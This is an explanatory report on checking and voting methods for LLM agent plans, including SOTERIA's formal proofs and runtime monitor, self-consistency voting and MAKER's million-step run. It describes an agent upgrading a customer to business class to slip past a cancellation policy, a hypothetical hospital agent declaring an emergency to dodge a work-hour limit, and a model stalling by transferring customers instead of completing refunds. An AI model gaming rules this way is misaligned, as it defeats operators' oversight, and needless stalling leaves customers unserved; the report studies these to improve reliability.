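The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, with a small model. Without checks, the agent answered none of the questions. With program checks and no planning step, it answered four of the five, and a second run of each gave the same result. The checked versions also had controls that stopped the agent repeating the same search, and those alone might explain the difference. Still, the programs produced eight of the nine corrections. The model judge produced the other when it flagged that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead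 of an answer, a fault that three lines of code could then catch. A hospital could use a model judge in the same way during exercises and write a program check for each fault the judge keeps finding.

Letting the planner write the checks creates another way for a plan and its check to fail together, because a planner that misreads a question is likely to write a test for the question as it misread it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a strong model splits a task into subtasks and writes a test for each one, in code or in English. On a set of hard programming tasks, a comparison system with a general-purpose model check got 71.6% of the tasks wrong, and the check had passed the result in every one of them. With the planner's own tests, wrong results passed in 23.0% of tasks, but the tests also rejected right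 results in another 21.6%. On school mathematics, the final answer was wrong in 6.4% of tasks, and all of those answers had passed the planner's tests.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give each judge two statements of which exactly one is true. For the evacuation, these might be "crew 2 works at most 12 hours" and "crew 2 works more than 12 hours". If two judges both accept both statements, they share an error, and we can tell without adding up the hours. The method gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two judges that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two judges that are right.

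### A proof before execution and a monitor during it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the whole plan with a check of every action. During setup, a language model turns a written policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting rules and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

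For each task, the model writes a plan made of states and the transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call and has a *guard*, a condition on the data so far that must hold before the system may take that transition. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The plan looks up the booking, works out its age, and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old. Otherwise, the plan refuses. Unlike a fixed timetable, an evacuation plan of this kind could send patient 3 north if the northern hospital still has a bed and south if it does not.

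Before the agent makes any call, the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that

- every tool call in the plan has valid inputs,
- the plan cannot get stuck, because some transition is always open until it ends,
- every path through the plan obeys every policy rule.

The cancellation plan fails on the last point. The policy requires checking that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip, but the plan has a path that cancels without this check. The model receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to eight times. If the proof still fails, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly proved plan.

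Routine procedures, such as a refund, come as ready-made sub-plans, so the model only has to combine them. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The proofs depend on the tools behaving as described. Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop.

During execution, the model receives the remaining steps as a flowchart but may depart from them. A runtime monitor checks each call, and when it blocks one, the flowchart shows the model another way forward. If a tool's result contradicts the tool's description, the run stops because the proofs no longer apply. A strict mode for high-stakes work requires a fully proved plan and blocks every call outside it.

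He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in three sets. Two sets covered airline and retail customer service, and the third, Toolathlon, covered long jobs involving files and documents. They compared Soteria with an agent with no safeguard, one with a language model as guard, and two with runtime rules in code. With Soteria, every model obeyed the formal rules in 100% of tasks, while no comparison system got above 93% on any set. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, with the best comparison system's share in brackets.

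| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

The most striking gain was for Opus on the retail tasks, and much of it came from reducing hesitation. Without safeguards, Opus often gathered all the facts for an exchange or refund but then transferred the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them with Soteria. Besides restraining careless models, a plan that specifies when to act can help cautious ones complete their tasks.

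To find out what each part of the system contributed, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. "Obeyed" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and "succeeded" is the share in which it also completed the task.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini obeyed | GPT-5.4-mini succeeded | Gemini 3 Flash obeyed | Gemini 3 Flash succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
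| With proof | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

The monitor raised obedience to 100% and also brought the largest rise in success. Prior proof added six percentage points of obedience for GPT-5.4-mini and two for Gemini. Since Dafny proved nearly all the plans once sub-plans were available, most of the remaining violations probably came from the model departing from a proved plan, which a prior proof can't prevent. Agent-C, which had no prior proof, also reached 100% with a monitor.

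The proof may contribute more on other tasks than the table shows. Some Toolathlon rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot make the agent take that action, but a proof can establish in advance that every path through the plan includes it. He and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on Toolathlon.

The monitor blocks calls that break the formal rules, and the 100% score is based on breaches of the same rules, so for prohibitions it mainly shows that the monitor works as designed. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected wrongly translated rules and added missing ones. This improved the rules, but the test no longer shows how the first version would have done on unfamiliar tasks.

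Such a score can leave out workarounds that the policy does not permit. In one airline task, an agent without safeguards upgraded a customer to business class so that the booking would qualify for cancellation. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flown flights. But its two cancellation rules require only that check and a qualifying booking, regardless of how the booking came to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the customer, looked up the booking again and checked for flown flights could apparently cancel it and still score 100%. Similarly, a hospital agent with permission to declare an emergency might do so just to get round the 12-hour limit.

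With the rules enforced, agents also left most of the Toolathlon tasks unfinished, completing only 9.3% to 18.6%. Opus completed 30.2% without any safeguard, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. Soteria's advantage in task success is also less certain than its advantage in following rules. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec, a monitor with no prior proof, averaged 48.0%, and their margins of error overlapped. Soteria broke no rules in these runs, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run. In the main airline test, Soteria cost about 12 cents per task with this model, compared with 3 cents without safeguards, because it writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation.

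## Voting on whole answers

The checks so far compare a plan with something outside the draft, such as written rules, the bed register, a second model or a person. Voting needs only more drafts. The operator asks the model the same question many times and takes the answer that comes up most often. Xuezhi Wang and others introduced this method in 2022 under the name *self-consistency*. It has four steps:

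1. Software sends the same prompt several times, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies.
2. It extracts the final answer from each sample and ignores the reasoning.
3. It counts how many samples gave each answer.
4. It returns the most frequent one.

*Agreement* is the share of samples that gave the winning answer.

Voting brought large early gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of them with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Correct reasoning on such problems leads to the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones, so the right answer can get the most votes even when most samples are wrong.

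### What to count in a plan

Valid evacuation plans can differ so much that 20 drafts will probably get one vote each if software counts only word-for-word matches as the same answer, so the operator has to count something other than identical wording.

Votes can be counted on a single decision, such as whether patient 9 can travel sitting up, on a field, such as each patient's destination, or on a normalised form of the whole plan. To normalise the plans before counting, a program could sort the trips by time, number identical ambulances in order of departure, and round times to five minutes. Two drafts that differ only in such details then count as one answer.

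Mouzouni (2026) points out in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that normalising can change the winner. Suppose four of ten drafts contain the same faulty plan, while the other six contain one valid plan written in three ways, two drafts each. The faulty plan wins by four votes to two without normalising, but the valid plan wins by six to four once its three versions are counted together. However, if the normalised form leaves out crew names, a plan that includes a ventilator nurse and an otherwise identical plan without one count as the same answer.

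Voting accuracy also depends on the rule used to read answers from the model's outputs. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) compared two such rules on the same stored outputs from one small model answering mathematics problems. Voting accuracy was 54.9% with one rule and 37.4% with the cruder one, which found no usable answer in 36.5% of the outputs.

Voting on fields has a more serious problem. Suppose the northern hospital has two beds left, and three drafts assign patients 7, 8 and 9 like this:

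| | Patient 7 | Patient 8 | Patient 9 | Beds needed in the north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | North | North | South | 2 |
| Draft B | North | South | North | 2 |
| Draft C | South | North | North | 2 |
| Winner of each vote | North | North | North | 3 |

Every draft satisfies the bed rule, but the combined plan breaks it and matches none of the drafts. This can happen even when agreement is high. If the north has ten beds and each of 11 drafts sends a different one of 11 patients south, then 10 of the 11 drafts (91%) send any given patient north, and the combined plan sends all 11 patients to the ten beds.

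Software can avoid assembling a plan that no sample proposed by returning the complete draft that matches the winning value in the most fields. If it combines the winning values instead, a verifier has to check the combined plan from the beginning, even if every draft passed. In a different design, the software votes on each step before drafting the next, so later votes can take earlier results into account.

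### Why the vote settles on the most frequent answer

As the number of independent samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. With enough samples, the answer the model is most likely to give therefore wins the vote, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and a scatter of other wrong answers the remaining 15%. If software breaks ties at random, the chance that the vote returns the right answer is:

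| Samples | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | Less than one in a million |

The small rise at ten samples occurs because the scattered answers almost never win a vote, so the two most common answers have fairly even chances. Beyond ten samples, adding more makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Accuracy therefore does not improve steadily with more samples on questions like this one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steady improvement as a property of the method.

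Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a formula for how fast this happens. If the leading wrong answer has probability w and the right answer has probability r, then n votes return the right answer with probability at most

`(1 - (sqrt(w) - sqrt(r))^2)^n`

In the example, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.9985, so the decline is slow. When the right answer is the most likely one, the same formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a wrong result, with the probabilities of the right answer and the runner-up replacing w and r, and the result multiplied by the number of possible wrong answers. If the right answer has 70% and two wrong ones have 20% and 10%, a vote over 30 samples is wrong at most 1.4% of the time. Voting works very well when the right answer is the most likely one and very badly when it isn't, and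 the operator can't tell from the votes alone which is the case.

The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. Gui and colleagues describe a pool of 20 answers, eight of them right, from which software draws nine at random and takes a vote. The right answer wins 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. To measure how well voting works, an operator therefore has to record which wrong answers match, as well as whether each answer is right.

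When a program can check the answer, checking is far better than voting. Suppose 40% of drafts are valid and the other 60% break a written rule. A sound verifier that checks ten drafts will find a valid one 99.4% of the time, because the chance that all ten are invalid is 0.6^10. This holds even if 45% of the drafts share one mistake.

### Certificates for the winner

If an operator checks the count after every sample and stops once one answer seems far enough ahead, the lead will sometimes be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests understate this risk because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Several recent stopping rules remain valid however often the operator checks.

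Some rules for deciding when to stop sampling work like a series of bets. The operator uses a few pilot samples to choose a candidate answer and a rival, then starts with one unit of play money and bets half the current total on the candidate before each fresh sample. A sample that gives the candidate multiplies the money by 1.5, a sample that gives the rival multiplies it by 0.5, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no more probable than the rival, the money does not grow on average, and a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 units to one in 20. The operator can therefore stop at 20 units and declare the candidate more probable than the rival, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong about that. Eight votes in a row for the candidate are enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6.

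*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduced the *Martingale Majority Certificate*, which certifies that the winner of the vote is the model's most frequent answer. For a 5% error limit, voting stops when the votes fit a range of possible leads 20 times as well as they fit no lead.

This certificate needs more than a lead over the runner-up, according to Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*. If the leading answer has 30% and hundreds of rare answers share the rest, the leader is clearly the most frequent answer but does not outweigh the others combined, and the certificate will rarely be issued. Their own method, CITE, certifies only that one answer, named in advance, is more frequent than every other single answer. The list of possible answers can be unknown and even infinite, which suits plans. CITE gives each of three calculations a third of the permitted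 error:

- A bet against the current runner-up has to reach 60 units, three times the usual 20.
- A lower bound shows how probable the named answer must be at least.
- An upper bound shows how probable an answer could be that has not yet appeared.

CITE stops when the bet has succeeded and the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. The second condition guards against a strong rival answer that, by chance, has not yet appeared. By CITE's formula, an answer missing from the first 12 samples could still have a probability of about 35%, and one missing from the first 50 could have a probability of about 12%.

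In a simulation meant to resemble language model answers, CITE issued a certificate within 512 samples in 93% of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate issued one within 2,048 samples in at most 0.2% of runs. On questions from emergency-room care, where the model Qwen3-30B mostly repeated one answer, CITE issued a certificate at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average.

Mouzouni derived another stopping rule for an unlimited set of answers and found that it cannot stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, however strongly the samples agree. An operator may draw only about ten samples per question, so this rule saves nothing in practice. The minimum of 53 is specific to Mouzouni's rule, since CITE stops after 12 samples on average, but even 12 is more than some operators would draw without a certificate.

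None of these rules certifies that an answer is correct, as Ota and colleagues make clear for CITE. CITE's 5% limits the chance of naming an answer that is not the model's most frequent one. In the example with 40% and 45%, CITE would eventually certify the wrong answer while still meeting its guarantee. Certifying correctness requires cases with known answers.

The rules also assume independent samples. Suppose software drafts the first ten trips of the evacuation once and then samples the remaining trips 100 times. Every sample shares those ten trips, so a certificate applies only to the remaining trips, given the first ten. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) show in *Realized versus Population Reliability* that drawing more samples with the same first ten trips cannot remove this limitation. Removing it requires samples with newly drafted first trips.

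They also warn against treating a certificate for a single question as evidence about a model in general. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its leading answer only 42.5% of the time on average. The stopping rule still certified a majority answer on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all be correct, but they do not show that the model has a majority answer on most problems.

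### How often the winner is wrong

Li and Long sampled nine answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For both models they tested, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on more than a quarter of the problems.

| Result of nine samples | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer had the most votes | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| The right answer tied for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |
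| The right answer appeared but lost | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| The right answer never appeared | 21.8% | 20.6% |

In most of the failures, none of the samples had a right answer. On 6.6% of the problems, a right answer was among the samples but lost the vote, and a sound verifier could have selected it. Li and Long cut off each sample at 1,024 tokens, so some samples may have ended before the model reached an answer. A longer limit might reduce the failures.

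A wrong answer that wins the vote would do less harm if it usually won by a narrow margin. Ding (2026) tested whether this is the case in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

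On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the winning answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate. The table shows how often the winning answer was wrong when agreement was at least 80%. The Claude figures come from a smaller test of 48 questions, with ten samples per question.

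| Model | Wrong despite at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

These rates would be lower on easy work, because the questions are hard and a few may have a wrong answer key. In both families, the largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but it was not the most accurate model. An operator who set an 80% agreement threshold with Sonnet and then upgraded to Opus might therefore release more wrong answers, though the Claude test is too small to show whether this would happen.

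Different prompts did not remove the errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every participant who asked the question got samples that were mostly wrong but had at least 80% agreement. Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of the winning answers fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. These tests were small, but they suggest that the hospital could list its three receiving hospitals in a different order for each sample, so that a preference for the first name on the list shows up as disagreement.

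### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted such errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions about science and general knowledge.

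Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes ten errors of each kind per 100 questions, and a larger one makes three that vary and ten that do not. The larger model is more accurate, but comparing samples can reveal only three of its 13 errors, compared with ten of the small model's 20.

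Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%. A method based on variation between samples scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors, which by definition leave no variation to detect. Methods that read the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors, but they also scored lower on these than on errors that varied.

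Independent samples do not protect against this. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether samples that agree on a wrong answer agree more than independent draws would. For each question, they estimated the model's preference for particular wrong answers from some sets of samples, then simulated independent votes with that preference. For five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. The models tended to make a particular mistake on each question, and separate samples repeated it. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder may come from differences between the participants' prompts.

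A second model can help, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found much more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as expected from their general habits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues included questions the second model got right, while Ding looked only at questions both models missed. A second model may therefore expose many repeated mistakes, but when it agrees with the first, both may well be making the same mistake.

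Most of these models are old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3 models date from 2024. The tests on Claude and the newer open models found the same kind of error, but none of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models will get many of the same questions right, so wrong answers should win the vote less often. But the results for Opus and Sonnet are a reason not to assume that high agreement has become a better sign of a right answer.

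### Where voting and disagreement help

Voting is useful when a question has one right answer, no program can check it, and the model's samples tend not to make the same mistake. Whether patient 9 can sit up, according to a ward's notes, may be such a question. If one sample in ten misreads the notes through carelessness, the others easily outvote it. But if the notes contain a misleading abbreviation, most samples may misread it, in which case voting will not help.

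The benefit also depends on the model. Li and Long found that nine votes were more accurate than one for Qwen2.5-7B on both school and competition mathematics, but the difference for GPT-4.1-mini was too small to establish. Adding more votes helps little once a small vote has removed the scattered errors. Gui and colleagues found that going from nine to 17 votes raised the accuracy of recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, by only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points.

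Stopping a vote early when answers agree can at least save money. In Ding's data, stopping at a consensus used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Li and Long tried stopping when one answer led by three votes, with a limit of nine samples. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B did as well under this rule as with 17 votes, using 21% of the tokens. These rules save samples by predicting the result of a larger vote, so they also keep its mistakes.

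Low agreement is a better reason to distrust an answer than high agreement is to trust it. In all 12 of Ding's comparisons, answers with higher agreement were more often right, although the link was weak. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step on GPQA, its winning answers were right 72% of the time with at least 80% agreement and, by subtraction, about 38% of the time below that. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 52% and about 35%, so even high agreement was a poor reason to trust its answers.

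In planning, the alarm works only for questions that all valid plans must answer the same way. Drafts that send patient 12 to different hospitals may all be valid. Suppose, however, that the coordinator asks which patients need a ventilator nurse, and 14 of 20 samples list the same six patients while the other 6 samples add a seventh. A vote would drop the seventh patient, but a nurse should check that patient, because an unnecessary check takes a minute and a patient whose need for a ventilator is missed can die.

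Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement to a larger model. The system got at most 36% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered them all. The larger model was more consistent on the difficult questions but no more accurate. The hospital should send cases with low agreement to a person or a program with better information, and use cases with known answers to decide how much disagreement is enough to refer a case.

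## Voting at every step of a long plan

Since long drafts rarely match each other, software can instead vote on one decision, fix the winner, and only then ask for the next. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took this idea to its limit in November 2025 in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

1. Engineers split the task into the smallest possible steps.
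2. For each step, software sends the model a fresh prompt with the overall strategy and the current state.
3. The model replies with an action and the state that results from it.
4. The software discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format.
5. It keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, then puts the winning state into the prompt for the next step.

Fresh prompts keep the text short, and that alone can prevent many errors. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, work through ledgers in one growing conversation. The model got 2.7% of transactions wrong while the conversation was under 2,000 tokens, and 71% once it passed 36,000.

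### How large a lead is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This assumption is pessimistic, since wrong votes spread over several answers are less likely to build a lead. Voting stops when either answer is k votes ahead.

Take k = 2 and the votes right, wrong, right, right. This sequence has probability p³(1 − p), and the right answer wins. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)³p. The first is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, and because the winner always has exactly k more votes, the ratio is always (p/(1 − p))^k. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

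`1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)`

If all steps have the same p and errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole task without an error is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. Here are the results for p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the length of MAKER's main test:

| Lead required | Steps decided wrongly | Chance of no error in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
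| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, makes errors about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead of only one more vote, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), or just over four when k is 4.

Less accurate models need far more votes. At p = 0.6, adding one vote to the required lead reduces the error rate by a factor of only 1.5. A 99% chance of finishing the same task then requires a lead of 46 votes and about 230 votes per step.

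Voting also takes fewer calls when each call covers only a small part of the plan. If one call handled 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy each, only about one reply in 23,000 would be fully correct, and the software would need several correct replies to settle the vote.

### A million moves without an error

The test was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may not go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that write out the whole solution fail on much smaller puzzles. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, cites an Apple study in which reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a similar collapse as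 the number of moves grows, even when the prompt gives an explicit method.

MAKER's prompt also supplied the method, which starts by moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and then alternates between making the only legal move that involves another disk and moving the smallest disk clockwise again. Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, because it was the cheapest proprietary model for the job. They calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. According to the formula, this requires an accuracy of about 99.64% per step. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

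Before the full run, the model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and got no step wrong both times. This is good evidence that errors on ordinary steps were independent, but the sample could easily have missed a few steps on which the model favoured a wrong answer. If there had been ten such steps among the million, the sample would have missed all ten about 90% of the time.

A few steps in the full run were unusually hard, and step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disk 2 on another peg. In the wrong replies, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Those replies agreed on the move but not on where disk 13 then appeared in the list, so the software counted them as two answers. This probably helped the right answer build its lead, since counting votes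 by the move alone would have combined the wrong votes. Extra samples drawn afterwards confirmed that the lead kept growing.

Discarding overlong or badly formatted replies also helped, by reducing the number of steps where the first two replies were both wrong. Independent errors would produce one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and fewer when it discarded both kinds. Discarding did little for average accuracy. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with something like one in 1,000 of the shorter ones, but long replies were so rare that removing them did not change the vote lead required.

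In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 2 lay under disk 1. It found three legal moves where the method allows only one, and repeated itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit. A length limit works here because all the steps are about equally easy. But in the evacuation, a long reply about patient 9 may be the only one that deals with a contradiction in the ward's notes, so the hospital should test any length limit on cases with known answers.

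### When the wrong answer is the favourite

The formula assumes that p is above one half. If a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win, just as taking more samples does in a vote on whole answers. This would happen at a step with a 40% chance of a right reply and a 60% chance of one particular wrong reply, even if every other step of the million had a 99% chance of a right reply.

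| Lead required | No error if every step is at 99% | No error if one step is at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 12% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 2% |

No value of k raises the task's success rate above 16%. This is not apparent from the average accuracy, because one step in a million barely affects it.

The same thing can happen in a short plan. Suppose 99 of the evacuation plan's 100 decisions are right 99.6% of the time and one is right 40% of the time. The average is still 99%. Without voting, 27% of drafts contain no error. Voting on each decision with a lead of 3 lowers this to 23%, because it makes the easy decisions almost always right but the hard one wrong more often. If all 100 decisions were right 99% of the time, the same voting would produce an error-free plan 99.99% of the time.

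Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested voting at every step on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers change places along a single line. They gave the models the strategy and accepted an answer for each step once it led by 3 votes. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 checkers on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-checker puzzle has only 195 moves. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 14 checkers on each side, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Length alone cannot explain that pattern. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time.

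The usual mistake was to drop or add a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The disks in Towers of Hanoi are numbered, which probably makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this. The hospital can likewise list patients by identifier, at no cost, instead of writing "six ventilated patients".

The paper's own remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead. The software first prompts the model for the next step several times and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then chooses the current step by a vote among the remaining sequences. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76% of runs, using nearly five times as many tokens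 as plain step voting. GPT-5.2 solved the 15-checker puzzle every time.

Voting still misses unanimous mistakes. These were so common for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers on each side that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first-round votes from 17 to 70, after which 80% of runs succeeded. Adding a second model might help, since the hard steps differed between models, but Pushkin and Abbé did not try it.

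### Keeping track of the state

MAKER votes on the new state as well as the move. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows why that matters with an experiment in which gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a procedure that turns text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of arithmetic. One model instance, the driver, made 196 calls in order and carried four numbers from each round to the next. In the hardest version, other instances of the same model did the arithmetic, and software sampled each calculation three times and returned the majority result to the driver.

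Voting removed almost all the arithmetic errors, which mostly came from subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32. Most failures began in the driver's bookkeeping, which was not put to a vote. The driver put numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated calls. A run with such a mistake still failed after every calculation was corrected. In seven long runs the driver skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. An error that recurs at the same place could also survive a vote over whole runs.

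With the provider that worked best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code were correct. Another 71 runs produced no code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted. Pai and Xian give no separate success rate for the version with voting, so the experiment shows which errors voting removed but not how often the whole system works.

In the evacuation, a similar design might use voting to choose each patient's destination but rely on a single model to track the number of free beds. An ordinary program should keep that count instead, because twenty votes on where patient 17 should go are of little use if the count in the prompt is wrong.

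The next step often also needs information that does not fit into a few numbers. Anchan and Sen calculate that in a million-step task, the rates of voting errors and of information loss at handoffs must both be near one in a million per step. Even with perfect votes, a one-in-a-million chance of losing information at each handoff would leave only about a 35% chance of finishing a task as long as MAKER's. MAKER's own task, Towers of Hanoi, avoids this problem because a list of disks describes the position completely.

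Their ledger test used written notes instead and had no voting. Each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note for the next agent listing the balance, the sums on hold and recent amounts.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting the work helped at every ledger length, but nine in ten of the longest ledgers still ended with a wrong balance. One step per agent is not always best, because every note can lose information. Anchan and Sen's formula weighs that loss against the errors that come with longer conversations, and gives about five transactions per agent for this ledger.

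### Plans without a supplied strategy

Cognizant describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as a next step. Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on planning with multiplication problems. Models proposed ways to split each problem into simpler ones, then voted on the proposals as well as the answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model had to find the steps itself, but each problem still had one right answer.

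In most planning, a step can be sensible on its own but bad for the plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. When an agent chose the best-looking link at each step, it often ended up in a part of the network from which it did not recover. A vote would tend to confirm such choices. For example, if most samples send the first ten patients to the nearest hospital, each vote may be unanimous, and the beds there may be full when the six ventilated patients arrive.

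Agents that work with real software also depart from the formula, because their errors tend to follow other errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. MAKER's estimates of p came from steps with correct inputs, so they give little information about what happens after a wrong answer has won a vote. The first error matters most, and voting at each step could catch it if it is a random slip.

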